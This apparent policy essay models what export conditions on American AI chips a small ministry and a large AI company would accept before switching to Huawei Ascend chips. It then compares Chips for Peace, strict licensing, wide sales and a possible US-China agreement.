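| Price of the American chips ($P_g$) | 100 | 10 |
| Expected loss from a cut-off ($K$), at a 10 percent chance | 20 | 1 |
| Net value before conditions | 180 | 5 |
| Value of the work on Ascend chips ($V_a$) | 280 | 0.75 |
| Price of the Ascend chips ($P_a$) | 90 | 0.75 |
| Expected loss from delays, faults and American penalties ($R_a$) | 40 | about 1 |
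| Net value of the alternative | 150 | 0 (builds nothing) |
| Highest acceptable cost of conditions ($C_{\max}$) | 30 | 5 |

The ministry could replace its whole order with 6,000 Ascend chips, so it would switch if the conditions cost it more than $30 million. The company would need a million Ascend chips, which is Huawei's entire output for 2026 in McGuire's middle scenario. It can get only 50,000, enough to replace 5 percent of its order. The company would therefore accept conditions costing up to $5 billion, or somewhat less if it could rent computing power elsewhere.

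The subsidy matters a great deal to the ministry. China Mobile's orders work out at about $24,000 per card, and at that price the ministry's limit would rise to $84 million even if the power and building cost nothing. Beijing could cover the $9,000 difference on the ministry's 6,000 chips for $54 million, but covering it on a million chips would cost $9 billion. Subsidies are therefore a much more realistic way for China to win small government projects than large commercial ones.

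### What moves the limit

| Change from the starting assumptions | Ministry's limit ($ million) | Company's limit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 5 |
| Better Ascend chips (two replace one American processor for the ministry, three for the company) | 0 | 5 |
| Huawei can fill any order | 30 | 5 |
| Better Ascend chips, and Huawei can fill any order | 0 | 1 |
| Huawei has nothing to export | 180 | 5 |
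| The chance of a cut-off doubles to 20 percent | 10 | 4 |
| The chance of an American penalty for using Huawei rises from 10 to 25 percent | 60 | 5 |
| No chance of an American penalty for using Huawei | 10 | 5 |

The company's limit drops by four fifths if Huawei improves both its Ascend chips and their supply. Improving only one doesn't change the limit, because the company still couldn't get enough of the better chips, and a million of today's chips would cost as much as the work is worth. So the company could accept an exporter's conditions year after year, with little warning before the limit drops.

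The limit on what the ministry will accept depends mostly on whether Huawei can spare 6,000 chips. If Huawei can't, the limit is six times as high. Conditions that look acceptable while Huawei is sold out could therefore lead the same ministry to choose Huawei once it has enough chips to sell.

American threats can raise or lower the limit. The guidance on Ascend chips adds to $R_a$, the risk of the alternative, and each extra dollar of expected penalty raises the limit by a dollar. Threats against users of American chips add to $K$, which lowers the limit. In its November 2026 rule, BIS says it may add foreign companies that take part in evasion to the Entity List, its export blacklist. An honest operator has less to fear from this than a smuggler, but it might still worry that a customer has an undisclosed Chinese owner.

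### The theory behind the limit

Three economists at Yale, Stanford and Columbia have studied how a dominant country, which they call a hegemon, can use the threat of withholding goods. In Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), a target $i$ gives in to the hegemon only if

$$V_i(\tau) - T_i \;\geq\; V_i^o.$$

- $V_i(\tau)$ is what the target earns if it keeps access to the hegemon's goods and changes its purchases as the hegemon demands. The symbol $\tau$ stands for those changes.
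- $T_i$ is the cost of anything else it hands over, such as money or political concessions.
- $V_i^o$ is what it earns if it refuses and loses every input the hegemon controls.

Under the participation constraint, the hegemon's demands can't hurt the target more than leaving would. In the model, the hegemon demands as much as this limit allows, so the target ends up exactly as well off as if it had refused.

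The targets foresee this and subsidise alternatives at home or restrict the hegemon's goods, which raises $V_i^o$ before the hegemon makes its demands. In the simplest version of the model, which concerns financial services, every country cuts itself off completely, because the hegemon would otherwise take the whole benefit of staying connected. Clayton and colleagues call this result stark, and their general model predicts only a tendency in that direction. There is some evidence of this tendency in chips. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), their article for the IMF, describes an analysis of earnings calls and analysts' reports which found that Chinese firms responded to American semiconductor controls by doing more research at home.

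A hegemon can sometimes gain by promising to demand less. For example, the ministry could spend $5 million to prepare its software in advance to run on either country's chips, which would make the Ascend system worth $20 million more to it. The ministry's limit would then fall from $30 million to $10 million.

If Washington always imposes the most costly conditions the ministry will accept, the ministry ends up with $150 million if it does nothing and $165 million if it prepares, so it prepares. But if Washington credibly promises to limit the cost of its conditions to $12 million, the ministry gets $168 million without preparing. The ministry saves the $5 million cost of preparing, and Washington can impose conditions that cost the ministry $12 million instead of $10 million.

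The promise only works if the ministry believes it. The economists suggest that a hegemon can make its promise credible by submitting to the rules of international organisations. A government that put Malaysia on a licensing list at three days' notice would probably have to bind itself in a similar way, because a speech would not convince the ministry.

### How much a small rival matters

A hegemon loses power much faster than it loses market share. In Clayton and colleagues' model, if a hegemon controls a share $\omega$ of a country's foreign supply of something and withholds it, the price of that supply rises by a factor of

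$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\omega}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how easily buyers can replace one country's product with another's. If $\sigma$ is 2, a hegemon with 99 percent of the supply can multiply the price by 100. With 90 percent it can multiply the price by 10, and with 80 percent by 5. The rival's first tenth of the market therefore does most of the damage. The IMF article argues that, for a medium-sized economy, a rival with 10 percent of the market is enough to resist much of the pressure.

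The economists measured this for finance and manufacturing with 2019 data, and AI chips fit the pattern only partly. The ministry needs so few chips that even a very small rival can supply all of them. The company might be unable to buy a million chips from Huawei even if Huawei had a tenth of the world market, which is far more than it has now.

The United States can also threaten to withhold other things along with chips. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026) traces a hegemon's power to its ability to coordinate threats across different relationships. A government that also relies on American weapons and banks has more to lose by refusing, so it will accept more demanding conditions. China can do the same with loans, ports and cheap goods. But a buyer that sees its chip supply tied to its weapons supply has another reason to look for other suppliers of both.

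### Cheap and costly conditions

The limit applies to all the conditions together. For the two imaginary buyers, some common ones might cost this much over five years:

| Condition | Ministry ($ million) | Company ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Location check, at $100 per processor | 0.2 | 20 |
| Compliance staff and audits | 10 | 50 |
| Ban on a fifth of the work the buyer had planned | 60 | 3,200 |
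| Highest acceptable total | 30 | 5,000 |

The ministry could accept the location check and the audits together, but the burden of the ban alone would be twice its limit. The company could accept all three conditions. Compliance is also proportionally harder for the ministry, because a small data centre needs much of the same paperwork as a large one. Audits take up a third of the ministry's limit and 1 percent of the company's.

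Waiting for a licence can cost more than any of this. The ministry's services are worth $60 million a year, so losing them for six months would cost it $30 million, which is its whole limit. An exporter could make its system much more acceptable to small buyers just by answering them quickly.

Conditions against diversion usually cost an honest buyer little. They require it to keep its chips, which a ministry that wants the chips for itself would do anyway, so its only expense is proving that it has kept them. As with location checks, better proof may also bring faster approval. Such conditions are expensive mainly for a company whose business depends on the users they exclude. If a fifth of the company's revenue came from Chinese tenants it couldn't replace, a ban on serving them would cost it the same $3.2 billion as the ban in the table.

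Conditions on a buyer's own AI work reduce $V_g$ because they stop the buyer from doing something it wanted the chips for. They are also harder to check. A server can determine roughly where a chip is without access to its work, but an inspector who wants to know whether a ministry is tracking protesters has to look at the ministry's records. These conditions also let a foreign government decide which of the buyer's domestic policies are acceptable. The UAE made a similar distinction when it accepted monitoring of G42's data centres but objected to restrictions on how it could use American fighter jets.

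A frontier company might still accept limits on its training if its competitors faced the same limits. Delaying new models by three months for safety tests harms a developer much less if the rule applies to every developer.

How much Washington can demand also depends on whether it asks a company or a government. In a May 2026 paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger point out that a hegemon can exploit the difference between how much a demand hurts the target and how much it benefits the hegemon. A data-centre manager who agrees to American audits considers the staff time and the lost tenants, but probably not the country's loss of bargaining power. The manager's government is more likely to consider that loss, so Washington may get the same audits for less in return by dealing with the company. Washington loses some of this advantage by dealing with a government, but the government may be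 able to influence firms that Washington can't easily reach.

### How much of a country's compute the conditions reach

A ministry that may not do a fifth of its work on American chips could do that fifth on 1,200 Ascend chips. To see how much computing power would remain under American conditions, convert the Ascend chips into American ones. If a country has $N_g$ American processors and $N_a$ Ascend chips, and $r$ Ascend chips do the work of one American processor, the covered share is

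$$s = \frac{N_g}{N_g + N_a / r}.$$

Suppose a country's government runs one system with 2,000 American processors and another with 10,000 Ascend chips. The country's commercial data centres have another 100,000 American processors. If $r$ is 5, the Ascend system is equivalent to 2,000 American processors.

| What is counted | American processors | Ascend chips | Share under American conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
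| The government's two systems | 2,000 | 10,000 | 50 percent |
| The whole country | 102,000 | 10,000 | 98 percent |
| Police and military work, if all of it runs on the Ascend system | 0 | 10,000 | 0 percent |

The share also depends on how powerful the Chinese chips are. If two new Ascend chips could replace one American processor, a system of 10,000 Ascend chips would leave only 29 percent of the government's computing power under American conditions, but still 95 percent of the whole country's.

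Whether 98 percent is enough depends on what the conditions are for. Surveillance needs far less computing power than a commercial data centre has, as does much military work, such as sorting drone footage. If one chip can analyse 50 video streams, 1,000 Ascend chips, about 0.2 percent of this country's computing power, can analyse video from 50,000 cameras. Like Malaysia, this country could move any use banned on American chips to its Ascend system, where American officials would no longer see it.

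Frontier training is easier to cover because it needs a lot of computing power in one place. If the company's 200,000 processors were all Nvidia B200s running at 35 percent of their rated speed on 8-bit numbers, they would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under four days. The 10,000 Ascend chips, if they were all 950s, would take about 11 months at the same percentage of their rated speed. A developer also needs computing power for experiments and failed attempts, so a laboratory with only the Ascend system would fall far behind.

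A patient government could still wait eleven months, and better training methods would shorten that time. For training, the size of the largest cluster without conditions is therefore more informative than the national share. Ten separate systems of 1,000 Ascend chips would give the same 98 percent share but would be much harder to use for one large model.

### Chips for Peace

The best-known proposal to trade chips for safety commitments comes from Cullen O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI. In O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), countries that join make three commitments:

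- They regulate their own frontier AI developers, with standards aimed at global catastrophes such as engineered pandemics or loss of control over AI systems.
- The countries that gain most from AI share the benefits, especially with poorer members.
- They work together to keep dangerous AI out of the hands of countries that don't join, using export controls on chips and cloud computing.

An international body would write the standards, and members would put them into their own laws. Inspectors and other members would check compliance. A country that broke the rules could lose its membership and with it access to frontier hardware and software.

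The plan fits the two imaginary buyers well. Its safety rules would burden the ministry very little, because O'Keefe leaves models without dangerous capabilities to each country's own laws. They would burden the AI company much more, but it has few alternatives, and its competitors in other member countries would face the same standards. Benefit-sharing, which could mean cheap access to models, computing power reserved for a country, training or cash, would help most where a Chinese offer is seriously tempting. If joining cost the ministry $40 million, $15 million of benefits would be enough to keep it in the plan.

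It is hard to choose benefits that both sides can trust. O'Keefe warns that a country could take its chips and model weights and then leave the agreement. Most of the chips would keep working for years. The other members could instead offer access to models and computers that they host, which they could withdraw at once. But a buyer that doesn't trust the members would worry about losing that access in a political quarrel, which raises its $K$. O'Keefe calls for technical and political tools that would make benefits both useful and safe to give, but does not claim to have found them.

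Poorer countries might also find the terms unfair even if they gained by joining. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) cites the political scientist Stephen Krasner's observation that a hegemon can make everyone better off while choosing the arrangement closest to its own ideal. O'Keefe would therefore involve the recipient countries from the start and ask them which benefits they want. That would probably make the agreement more durable, but also more expensive for the countries that pay.

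### Strict licensing

The United States already requires licences for many buyers. Strict licensing has a large practical advantage over a treaty because no other country has to sign it. BIS can demand a lot from a company that wants 200,000 processors, and it can refuse an applicant that looks like a front for someone else. The Carnegie Endowment warned in May 2025 that largely removing controls on countries other than China would allow large-scale smuggling to continue. In December 2026, Jensen Huang told senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

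But a system designed for the large buyer can easily lose the small one. The ministry's $30 million limit has to cover the paperwork, the audits and the wait, and BIS gains little security by delaying an order of 2,000 processors. Each sudden tightening also raises $K$ for buyers who had nothing to do with it. If the ministry came to expect a 25 percent chance of a cut-off, its limit would fall to zero and it would reject any condition that added to its costs.

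Exempting small orders, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done, would reduce this problem. A smuggler could split a large order into many small ones, so BIS would still need to know who the buyers were. The Carnegie Endowment preferred to keep different tiers of countries, treat partners such as India, Israel and Poland better, and use chips to bargain with countries that both the United States and China are courting. CNAS (2025) recommended stronger enforcement and help for useful AI applications abroad, so that fewer governments would want frontier computing power of their own. A country that gets good medical or farming software from an American company may not need a national cluster, though this would do little for a ministry that wants to keep its data at home.

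### Wide sales with few conditions

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, wanted America to "saturate the global demand while we have this market to ourselves" (Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*). He meant demand outside China, and saw good arguments for keeping leading-edge chips from China itself. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said of winning the AI race that "the metric is market share" (Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025)). Huang takes a similar view.

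The economic theory supports part of this. If the first tenth of the market gives a rival most of its influence, keeping Huawei from getting that tenth is worth a lot. Without conditions, the ministry would be $30 million better off with American chips, and Huawei would have to cut its subsidised price by another third to win the order. The ministry would also have less reason to prepare for a switch.

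A large market share is only useful for governing AI if the chips come with conditions. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) points out that American companies cannot control what customers run on the chips they have bought. Chinese developers trained 100 of the 103 models the article counted for 2024 on American hardware, and many Western companies run Chinese open models on American chips. Nvidia chips run Chinese models as readily as American ones, unlike Huawei's 5G equipment, which ties the buyer to Huawei's software. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the executive order on AI exports, has acknowledged that Washington could subsidise a data centre abroad that ends up running Chinese models.

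If Washington sold chips freely now and planned to add conditions once buyers depended on them, buyers could foresee this as easily as a cut-off and prepare for it. The chips they already owned would also keep working. To stop buyers from preparing, Washington would have to promise not to add costly conditions later, and keeping that promise would leave it with little beyond its market share.

Nvidia accepts some duties to prevent diversion. Huang told the Senate that the company had introduced Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect smuggling, and that no company could stop smuggling alone. Giving an honest ministry fast approval, with checks against diversion, would be close to what Sacks wanted and would still give BIS some of what it wants from strict licensing. The two sides disagree much more about data centres with Chinese tenants, where the conditions are expensive but leaving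 them out is risky.

AI Frontiers favours renting out chips located in the United States and closely allied countries over selling them. The owner could check customers, watch for large training runs and cut off anyone who broke the rules, while earning a steady income. The buyer would avoid the cost of a data centre, but its expected loss from a cut-off would be much higher than if it owned the chips, so renting suits a start-up better than a defence ministry. The events of June 2026 gave buyers more reason to fear a cut-off. Besides making Anthropic suspend two models, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

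### An agreement that includes China

O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should be able to join Chips for Peace, and concedes that it would be seriously weaker without China if China builds an independent chip industry. The reason is visible in the buyer's comparison. If the United States and China both attached the same condition to their chips, its cost would appear on both sides:

$$V_g - P_g - K - C \;\geq\; V_a - P_a - R_a - C$$

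$C$ then no longer affects the choice between them. The ministry could avoid the condition only by building nothing, so it would accept a condition that cost it up to $180 million, instead of $30 million. The limit is also $180 million when Huawei has nothing to export, but here it would stay that high even after Huawei had plenty. The condition would also cover all the country's chips, including those in its police and military systems.

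An agreement between the United States and China could contain only conditions that both governments want. China is very unlikely to help keep American chips out of Chinese laboratories, so the diversion rules that matter most to BIS would have to stay outside the agreement. Neither government seems likely to restrict surveillance or military work by its friends. The most plausible subjects are the dangers O'Keefe has in mind, such as models that could help someone make a biological weapon, because these threaten both countries. O'Keefe saw some early signs in 2024 that China was open to cooperation on catastrophic risks.

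Each government would be tempted to cheat. In the example, the ministry values American chips $30 million more than Huawei's when the conditions are equal. If China secretly waived a condition that cost the ministry $40 million, Huawei would win the sale. Each government would therefore need to check the other's exports and the data centres that use them, which is much more intrusive than checking a location signal from a chip.

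Third countries might not welcome the agreement either. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's *The Great Game* (2026) models two hegemons that trade with each other and compete for influence over other countries. Their rivalry can help those countries, because each hegemon gives them an alternative to the other. When the hegemons accommodate each other, those countries can end up worse off. Egypt and Malaysia would no longer be able to use one side's offer to seek a better one from the other, and they would have more reason to support a chipmaker outside the agreement. Sharing benefits with them could reduce that risk, but would leave less for the parties to the agreement.

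The model also suggests that an agreement could become harder to reach as it becomes more useful. Clayton and colleagues find that each hegemon has more reason to hold the other back when their products are close substitutes, because a stronger rival gives other countries a better alternative. While Huawei has few chips to spare, Washington can impose many conditions without Beijing's help. Once Huawei can supply any country that asks, Washington would need that help much more, but both governments would also have more to gain by competing for buyers.
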